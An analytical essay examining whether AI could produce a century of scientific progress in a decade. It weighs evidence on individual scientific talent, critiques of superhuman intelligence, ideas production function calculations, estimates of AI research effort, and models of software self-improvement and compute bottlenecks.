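So a field can lose one of its best minds and do about as well, perhaps better, because others take up the work. This is a reason to worry about filling science with copies of one excellent mind. The copies might discourage other approaches as a living star scientist does, and unlike the scientist, they would never die. But an AI has no career to protect, so a developer could tell some of the copies to challenge the accepted view, as outsiders do.

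Evidence from scientists' arrivals is more encouraging than evidence from their deaths. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and 26 of the dismissed chemists found work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared American patenting in 60 technology classes where the émigrés were active with 106 classes where only other German chemists were. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields.

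The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off anyway, so Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for the American market. The estimate then rose to 71 per cent. Allowing for existing trends in each field lowered the estimate most, so its exact size is uncertain. The émigrés took out only 157 American patents of their own over the whole period. Their effect came mainly from attracting new people to their subjects, and they did not make established American inventors more productive.

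Twenty-six people thus seem to have influenced a large part of a country's chemical research. But they brought knowledge as well as ability, and German chemistry had led the world. An AI that learned chemistry from published papers would have much less to teach people who can read the same papers. New arrivals can also crowd others out. Moser and colleagues cite a study of Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States. It found that American mathematicians in the same fields then published less, possibly because they had to compete for journal space and other resources.

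### The case from biology

Amodei makes the strongest argument that more ability would bring many more discoveries. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks abundant, creative talent could make them at least ten times as frequent.

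He has several reasons. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were small and looked unpromising at first, so money can't have been the main factor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. Scientists could often have made them years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. By his account, biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way.

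The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987 biologists found a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, but they did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012, five years after they knew what CRISPR did. A better mind could still have shortened the first twenty years, since the crucial clue came from comparing the mysterious sequences with the DNA of known viruses, which anyone could do at a computer. But it could not have made the comparison before other people had sequenced the right viruses.

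Repeated success doesn't prove skill either. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money, better students and more freedom, which make a second discovery more likely. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* raises this possibility about James Watson and Francis Crick. Several groups were racing to find the structure of DNA, and the commenter thinks any competent team with the right tools would have found it within months. Both men did more impressive work later, but by then the world had begun to treat them as geniuses, so it is hard to say how much of that work was due to talent.

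Still, Amodei's argument requires only that ability explain part of the pattern. The Olympiad results support this, because they measure talent before anyone has had a career. His tenfold figure goes well beyond what those results show, and so far it is a judgement by someone who knows the field.

### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence comes from people, and the differences between people may be a bad guide to minds outside the human range. One reason is competition. The gold medallists have a fifty-fold advantage in winning Fields Medals, but at most four people win one every four years, so a million new mathematicians as good as the gold medallists would not win fifty times as many. Citations, jobs and grants are also partly won in competition. Some of the apparent effect of being clever therefore comes from being cleverer than one's rivals, and that part would disappear if everyone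 were equally brilliant.

Estimates based on human ability could just as easily be too low. Someone who studied only chimpanzees would find that some crack nuts better than others, and might conclude that a cleverer ape would crack them a little faster. They would have no evidence that a cleverer ape could do organic chemistry. Similarly, studying human mathematicians would not show whether another mind could grasp theories that no person can hold in their head.

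Amodei's forecast stays fairly close to the human range, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong complains that he gives no reason for AI to stop at about the level of the best humans. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to his essay, where he says that powerful AI will probably be used to create still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because further gains in intelligence help less once other factors limit progress. This is plausible for a single task with a fixed method, but less convincing over a decade, since Amodei himself expects smarter minds to find ways around many of the obstacles, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

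### Arguments that minds have a low ceiling

Some critics doubt that there is much room above the human level. Kelly, whose five assumptions appeared earlier, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly also holds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind designed to do everything will lose to specialised ones at each task. He expects many strange new kinds of mind, but none that surpasses humans in everything.

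Kelly is right that no single scale ranks squirrels, calculators and people, though Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds his arguments unconvincing. The claim about research doesn't need such a scale. It needs minds that are better at research, and a collection of specialists would do. Kelly himself points out that machines as a class beat people at every physical task, though no single machine does. That was enough for an industrial revolution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers similarly replied that even a biased measure captures something people care about, so a machine that scored far above them on it would be enormously important.

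Parts of Kelly's essay have aged badly. He found no evidence that AI performance, as opposed to spending on AI, was doubling at regular intervals. METR has since measured regular doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, at least in software. General-purpose models have also done better than his remark about trade-offs suggests, since the same models can write software and prove theorems. The trade-offs he describes are real when the budget is fixed, but budgets have grown enormously.

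Kelly also asks how anyone knows that humans aren't already near the maximum possible intelligence. No one has proved that they aren't, but it seems unlikely that they are, because brains are so slow and small compared with machines. The logician Selmer Bringsjord tried to derive a ceiling from the theory of computation, arguing that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't need to leave its class. If human brains belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do the minds of mice, apes and Einstein, and there is no reason to think that Einstein was close to the top of that class.

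A more technical objection is that some problems are solvable in principle but hopeless in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that problems a computer can solve may differ greatly in difficulty. A computer can find out whether two numbers have a common factor in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller one, which is at most about 500 steps for hundred-digit numbers. Other problems seem to require something close to trying every possibility. With 300 yes-or-no choices, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Each added choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could search all the combinations for only 20 more choices in the same time.

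Chalmers reasoned that people will probably create AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argues in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no such method exists unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Few computer scientists believe that the two are the same.

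The theorem depends on a very demanding definition of improvement. Each new system must quickly solve every problem, up to a growing size, in one of the hardest families in NP. Human scientists, including Einstein, have made discoveries without being able to do this, and engineers get by with approximations or with methods that work well on the cases they actually meet. Chalmers adds that his argument needs an extendible method only for the step from human-level AI to something somewhat better, which takes only a small improvement. Computational hardness limits what any mind can do, but it doesn't put the limit near the human level. It may still put some questions, such as the exact quantum behaviour of a large molecule, out of reach of pure calculation, so even a superb chemist would have to approximate or run experiments.

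Chaotic systems set a stricter limit. Small errors in measuring their starting point grow exponentially, and Amodei concedes that even an enormous increase in computing power would extend predictions only slightly. Suppose that errors double every day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend a reliable forecast by ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by twenty. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* treats prediction as the main purpose of cognition, and its argument is strongest for chaotic systems.

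However, research seldom requires long forecasts of chaotic systems. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule of air around a wing, but engineers can still design an aeroplane that flies, and its pilot corrects for gusts as they come. Chaos would hinder a mind planning a country's economy twenty years ahead much more than one looking for a better battery.

Kelly's last objection is to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking. Amodei agrees that thought can't replace missing data, but he envisions AI as a virtual biologist that would also design experiments, direct people and robots to carry them out, and invent new instruments. How much that helps will vary between fields. A mathematician can go a long way with thought alone. Particle physicists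 already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei suspects that a superintelligent physicist would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

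## How more research effort turns into faster progress

A thousand times as much research effort would not make technology advance a thousand times faster. Economists relate the two with an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress for any amount of research effort and any level of technology. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to argue for a century of progress in a decade:

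growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort and A is the level of technology (TFP). The constant α sets the units and cancels out of everything below. The effect of more research effort on the speed of progress depends on the two exponents.

The first, λ (lambda), reflects the effort wasted when many researchers work at once and duplicate each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, twice the effort makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and 100 times the effort makes it about 30 times as fast.

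The second, β (beta), reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 2.4, an estimate by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, once technology has doubled, the same researchers can raise it at only a fifth of the earlier rate. Restoring the earlier rate takes about nine times as many researchers, rather than five, because the extra ones duplicate some of each other's work.

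Growth is steady when the extra researchers exactly make up for the growing difficulty. If researchers increase at a rate g_S and technology at a rate g, then S^λ grows at λ × g_S and A^β grows at β × g. The growth rate stays constant only if these are equal, so

g = λ × g_S ÷ β.

If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, roughly the average since 1930, the equation gives TFP growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. This is close to actual TFP growth, but the match doesn't confirm the equation, because Bloom and colleagues estimated β from the same history.

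The formula includes how fast research effort grows but not how large it is, so a single jump in effort speeds progress up only for a while. The million AI copies from the previous section, working at 50 times human speed, would raise the world's research effort sixfold. Technology would at first grow by 4.8 per cent a year instead of 1.25 per cent. If total effort then kept rising by 4 per cent a year, that growth would fall to 2.8 per cent after ten years. The decade would bring roughly 28 years' worth of normal progress, and technology would eventually settle at a level 75 per cent higher than it would otherwise have reached. To get a century of progress in a decade, the number of artificial researchers would have to keep growing.

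### The century-in-a-decade calculation

To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that pace, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times faster than it used to. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by a further 29, so effort ends up at roughly 620 times its original level (21.5 × 29).

A sudden 21-fold jump is unlikely, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculated that, without one, effort would need to grow by about 100 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 over ten years. Solving the equation exactly gives a higher figure of 2.2 times a year, or about 2,700-fold in all, because the early years contribute little when effort starts from its present level.

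They then compare this requirement with what AI might supply. Their decade begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, which would normally take more than 300 years. Solving the equation exactly gives about 33 times and 280 years, but either result is far more than a century of progress.

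On these numbers, technology would be improving by about 65 per cent a year by the end of the decade, some thirty times the peak American rate. Either the world would change beyond recognition, or the equation or its inputs are wrong.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the conservative scenario. Its table gives a ten-million-fold rise, but the text later gives "ten billion-fold" for apparently the same case. The web version has the same mismatch, and its conclusion gives a third figure, a millionfold, for a case in which AI improves at half its current rate. The ten-billion figure looks like a mistake, since the 300-year result uses the table's figure, and the scenario's 10,000-fold rise in efficiency and 1,000-fold rise in computing multiply to ten million. The discrepancy doesn't change the verdict under the basic equation, which gives about 230 years of progress for a millionfold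 rise and about 440 for a ten-billion-fold rise.

The forecast has no fixed start date for the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades. They allow that a few years might pass before the extra research affects technology, but they think this lag would delay the century of progress rather than prevent it.

### Changing the exponents

Economists know little about λ. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates because they varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse took their assumed value of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues. They also cite work by Jones and Williams that puts λ above 0.5.

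The value of λ could be closer to 1 for AI than for people. When the research profession expands, it takes in people with less talent for research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this accounts for about half of what looks like duplication. Copies of an AI are all equally able, so adding more of them would not lower the average talent.

Researchers who rely on the same AI tools may all end up with the same ideas, a concern that Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) discuss in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. They cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who had adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who hadn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. The narrowing is small, and the threefold difference may arise partly because scientists who take up AI already publish more. But the study covers human scientists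 using AI as a tool. The ideas of a million copies of one model, with no human colleagues to disagree with them, might overlap much more.

The estimate of β depends on the value assumed for λ. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s without speeding up growth. Either duplicated research or ideas getting harder to find could explain this, so assuming more duplication (a lower λ) lowers the estimate of β.

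As a result, β drops out of the final answer. If ideas get harder to find more quickly than economists think, artificial researchers will achieve less, but so will a normal century of human research, by the same proportion. Measured in years of normal progress, the result depends only on λ, how fast research effort grew in the past, and how fast AI makes it grow. So someone who doubts the forecast because ideas are getting harder to find needs a further argument, since the calculation already allows for that.

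MacAskill and Moorhouse use "normal" to mean the progress the world would make if the number of researchers kept growing by 4 per cent a year. Without AI, that growth is unlikely to last another century because population growth is slowing, so a benchmark based on what human researchers would actually achieve in the next hundred years would probably be lower.

### Changing the shape of the equation

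So far the equation treats research as pure thought. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs, by which they mean laboratories, equipment and manual work. They split research effort into cognitive effort C and physical inputs P, and combine them as

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

The 0.7 comes from American figures, in which about 70 per cent of research and development spending goes on labour. If P stays fixed, a tenfold rate of progress needs 80 times as much cognitive effort at once, instead of 21.5 times, followed by growth of 57 per cent a year instead of 40. The total increase needed over the decade rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold in their main argument, and their conservative scenario still easily exceeds that.

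Research on AI itself seems to have a similar split, between labour and the computing used for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour an exponent of about 0.67.

This version still assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. With a thousandth of the laboratories it needs, a field could keep up its pace by having about 19 times as many thinkers, which is hard to believe of a field that has to test its ideas on patients. (Weak-link models, in which the slowest step limits everything else, drop this assumption.)

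A second footnote contains the most damaging variation, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose additional researchers first take on work that many people can do at once. Eventually the only work left has to be done in sequence, such as waiting for one experiment's results before designing the next, and more researchers can hardly help. To model this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S^λ with the logarithm of S, which rises by the same amount every time effort is multiplied by ten. They set the scale so that a little extra effort today has the same effect as it did under S^λ, and they leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

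A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times faster. Progress would pass ten times the normal rate in the eighth year, and the decade would bring about 70 years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this equation their case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. Restoring β = 2.4 cuts the decade's total to about 38 years.

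The error in the size of the conservative scenario matters here, because under the logarithmic model a ten-billion-fold rise would bring 96 years of progress, while the scenario's actual ten-million-fold rise would bring 70.

The table compares these versions. In each, research effort starts at its present level and grows by the same percentage every year for ten years.

| Version of the equation | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
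|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's values (λ = 0.75) | 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| No duplication (λ = 1) | 900-fold | 310 years |
| More duplication (λ = 0.5) | 27,000-fold | 220 years |
| λ = 0.75, physical inputs fixed | 80,000-fold | 170 years |
| λ = 0.5, physical inputs fixed | 2-million-fold | 120 years |
| Logarithm, ideas no harder to find | 26-billion-fold | 70 years |
| Logarithm, ideas harder to find | no realistic amount | 38 years |

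If research output follows a power law in effort, the conclusion holds for a wide range of exponents. With thought as the only input, the exponent λ would have to fall to about 0.27 before a ten-million-fold rise in effort failed to produce a century of progress. The choice between a power law and a logarithm matters far more than the value of the exponent. If the level of technology stayed fixed while effort rose ten-million-fold, research would become about 178,000 times as productive per year under the power law, but only 13 times as productive under the logarithm.

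We can't tell from history whether progress follows a power law or a logarithm as research effort grows, because nobody has observed a rise in effort anywhere near ten-million-fold. The best evidence is the twentyfold rise since the 1930s, which took most of a century, and laboratories and instruments grew along with the number of researchers. Predicting the effect of a ten-million-fold rise in thinking alone is therefore a huge extrapolation. The answer probably varies by field, with mathematics closer to the power law and drug trials closer to the logarithm.

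### Counting artificial researchers

The other input to the calculation is the fivefold annual growth in AI research effort. Nobody can observe this effort directly, so MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it from trends in computing.

The computing used to train the largest models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods also cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two-thirds each year. Together, these make "effective" training computing grow more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each doubling of effective training computing halves the computing needed to run a model of a given ability, so running efficiency also grows tenfold a year. The amount of computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year. The AI "population" therefore grows 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5), while the number of human researchers grows by 4 per cent.

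The tenfold growth in running efficiency is the least certain of these figures. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with the falling price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2022. That price dropped from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in under three years. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Counting cheaper chips as efficiency and then multiplying by the growth in chips counts some of the gain twice.

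One of their footnotes implies a lower figure. Halving the size of a language model halves the compute needed to run it. A smaller model also needs less training data, so the compute needed to train it falls to about a quarter. By this rule, running efficiency grows only as the square root of training efficiency, so a tenfold gain in training efficiency would cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of about 3.2.

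*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions and removed the effect of cheaper chips. They estimated that efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate is based on a small number of models over a short period.

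*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects current estimates for the other trends. The table shows them beside the figures MacAskill and Moorhouse used.

| Growth per year | MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Estimates collected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest models | 4.5-fold | 4- to 5-fold, with little data since 2024 |
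| Efficiency of training | 3-fold | 1.5- to 10-fold |
| Efficiency of running | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Computing available to run models | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold (all AI chips) |
| AI population at a fixed level of ability | 25-fold | about 10-fold |

The trends in hardware have held up, and the supply of chips has grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Their main figure of 25-fold a year looks too high, but tenfold is still twice what their conservative scenario requires.

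That scenario also has problems, because in it training runs have stopped growing. It assumes that training efficiency would still improve 2.5-fold a year and would make models more efficient to run by the same factor. Under the square-root rule, the efficiency of running them would improve only 1.6-fold a year, and research effort would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. The basic equation still gives about 175 years of progress in the decade, or just over 100 if physical inputs stay fixed.

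Efficiency might also nearly stop improving once training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old models with and without particular inventions, and concluded that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help only at larger scale. They accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold, of which only 2.6-fold, or about 9 per cent a year, was independent of scale. If efficiency improved that slowly, nearly all the growth in research effort would have to come from computing, which doubles each year. The basic equation would then give 98 years of progress in the decade, or about 56 with physical inputs fixed.

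Even the doubling is uncertain. In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing, yet the computing used to run AI grows a thousandfold. Companies can spread that computing over many sites more easily than a single training run, and newer chips do more work per watt. But a shortage severe enough to stop training runs from growing would surely also slow the growth of computing used to run AI.

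### Whether more copies are more researchers

Multiplying a model's efficiency by the world's computing power gives the number of copies that the world could run. Treating this number as research effort assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can match a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

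Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model of AI research, people must do the remaining tasks, and no amount of AI work on other tasks can fully make up for leaving those undone. Under his central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, no matter how many copies ran.

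MacAskill and Moorhouse partly avoid this objection by starting their decade at parity, when AI can do almost all of the thinking that research requires. But AI could match the total human contribution earlier by doing an enormous amount of a few kinds of work. In that case, adding more copies would achieve much less than their equation implies.

They also argue that counting copies understates the growth of AI research effort, because developers can use better training to make models cleverer instead of cheaper. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with suggestions from four world-class players. The game shows how much quality can matter, but it also supports Tadepalli's point, because it isn't clear that any number of extra voters would have beaten Kasparov.

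There is some evidence on how many extra copies a better model is worth. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the computing used to run AI by a measure of the models' capability raised to a power. Their values imply that doubling effective training computing is worth as much as running two to four times as many copies. If so, MacAskill and Moorhouse's one-for-one conversion is about right or too cautious, provided that developers spend the gains on more capable models. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that the underlying estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and model generations. It is also unclear whether the same ratio holds for choosing a good research question.

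Finally, AI is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure total research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending, assuming that organisations spend their money where it helps most. If running AI took up 5 per cent of a laboratory's budget, ten times as much AI work would raise its total research effort by only about 12 per cent. If AI took up 70 per cent, the same increase would raise it fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's version with physical inputs corresponds to the second case, in which AI has taken over all of labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing AI companies use to run AI for their own research, so outsiders do not know how close even these companies are to that point.

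## AI that designs better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated the growth of AI research effort from trends that human researchers produced. If AI takes over the research that improves AI, that growth will depend partly on AI itself. Better AI would do more research, and that research would produce better AI, in the repeating loop behind Good's intelligence explosion.

Most of the recent work on this loop concerns software, meaning the algorithms, code and training data behind an AI system. A company can use better software almost at once, while better chips need factories that take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the software loop in detail. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as several employees of AI companies.

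By one estimate, a single company could run 20 million artificial researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate is based on OpenAI's computers, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI agent produces on research tasks lasting up to a working day. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. But the estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

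### When the loop speeds up

The ideas production function from the previous section needs two changes. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a given computer can do with it. Research effort S now comes entirely from AI, so it equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A:

S = C × A

Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

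growth rate of A = α × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If C stays fixed, only the exponent λ − β matters. Each time software efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

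r = λ ÷ β

The loop speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. For the American economy as a whole, the values in the previous section (0.75 and 2.4) give an r of about 0.3. AI software would have to be much easier to improve than technology in general for the loop to speed up.

Progress could still surge if r is below 1. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of artificial ones would speed it up a great deal at first, and then the pace would decline.

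Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for a different number, which is called p here to avoid confusion. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by A gives the absolute rate at which A changes:

rate of change of A = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

Here k stands for α × C^λ. Since p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the threshold for acceleration is the same whether it is expressed in r or p. Away from the threshold, r and p usually differ. For example, the economy-wide values give an r of 0.31 but a p of −0.65.

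### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and results by existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold.

The uncertainty is large, though. The 90 per cent range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The last two ranges extend well below 1.

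Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that today's language models rely on. They also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

A second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing about 3.7-fold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

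Both methods could be biased. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools, which would make them too low.

Chan and colleagues used the first set of estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They start from the present pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and so on. Nine doublings take 17 months in total. After about eight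 and a half, the pace is ten times today's, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation may underestimate early progress, because a sudden jump from thousands of researchers to millions would make even the first doubling faster. But its λ of 1.40 is strangely high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ below 1. With the same r and a λ of 0.75, the tenfold acceleration would take about 30 months instead of 17. The 17-month result also requires software to become about 370 times more efficient without running into any other obstacle.

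### Why the curve need not go to infinity

If the doublings in that calculation continued forever, they would take only 19 months in total, after which software would be infinitely efficient. Nobody expects this to happen. Ord's paper explains which assumptions produce the infinite result and how growth could accelerate without it.

One of them is that the rate of change is a power of A. Suppose instead that there are A researchers and that each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from having more colleagues. Then

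rate of change of A = A × log A.

The growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually outgrows any exponential. But it never becomes infinite. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t),

where A₀ is the starting value. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is finite at every date. The general test is to add up the time that each small increase in A takes. For A^p with p above 1, the total time to infinity is finite. For A × log A, it is infinite.

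The other assumption is that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, AI has to find an improvement and someone has to build it into a working system before the improvement can speed up the next round of research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it stays fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite, however large each improvement is.

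For A to become infinite, generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, take two years in total, even if there are infinitely many. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also get ever shorter, but their total grows without limit. Solomonoff's chip designers met this condition in theory, because each doubling halved the time to the next.

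The time between AI generations probably can't shrink to zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential once the time between generations stopped falling, and then level off.

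None of this seriously weakens the claim that designed minds could speed up research. A tenfold or hundredfold acceleration doesn't require infinite growth, and fast exponential growth could transform AI within a few years.

### More researchers or better ones

In the equation S = C × A, every improvement in software counts as an increase in the number of researchers. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or labour, rather than intelligence. Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability shows why the difference matters.

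In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more kinds of work, but the same computers have to cover all of them, so the total amount of artificial labour stays the same.

Tadepalli then estimates one version of r for efficiency and another for capability. Efficiency is simpler to estimate because researchers have tracked how quickly the computing needed for a fixed task has fallen. For capability, he combines the growth in METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This relies on the big assumption that AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks.

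| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. The more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Time horizons have recently grown even faster than he assumed, but that won't speed up the loop much if efficiency is limiting it. The growth of efficiency is also uncertain, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

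### The computing that experiments need

Tadepalli's model leaves out another constraint, which is the large amount of computing power researchers need to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other development work. Millions of artificial researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for computers.

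Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which experiments account for two-thirds of research effort and the computing for them stays fixed. Only the remaining third then grows with the number of researchers, so their estimates of r fall by two-thirds. Even the highest drops from 1.89 to 0.63. In this version of the model, the loop fades in all three fields.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a stricter formula, in which thought can replace computing only up to a point. With today's amounts of computing (K) and thought (L) both set to 1, and equal weights on the two, it is

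pace of progress = (½ × K^(−0.2) + ½ × L^(−0.2))^(−5).

As L grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 2⁵, or 32 times the present one. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could therefore speed up AI progress only about thirtyfold. That would still be enormous, but it would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research could get no faster. This limit also depends heavily on the exponent, and nobody has a good estimate of its value. Changing −0.2 to −1 (and −5 to −1) lowers the limit to a factor of two.

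Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same computers can run more of them each year. If that continues, computing power need not limit the loop.

Whether this reply works depends on how large experiments have to be. If a useful experiment needs 1 per cent of the computing that goes into a leading model, and companies always train the largest model they can, then a fixed stock of computers can run the same number of useful experiments however efficient the software becomes. But if researchers can learn what works in large models from experiments of a fixed, small size, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other methods help only at large scale.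 Chan and colleagues conclude that the question can't be settled with the existing data.

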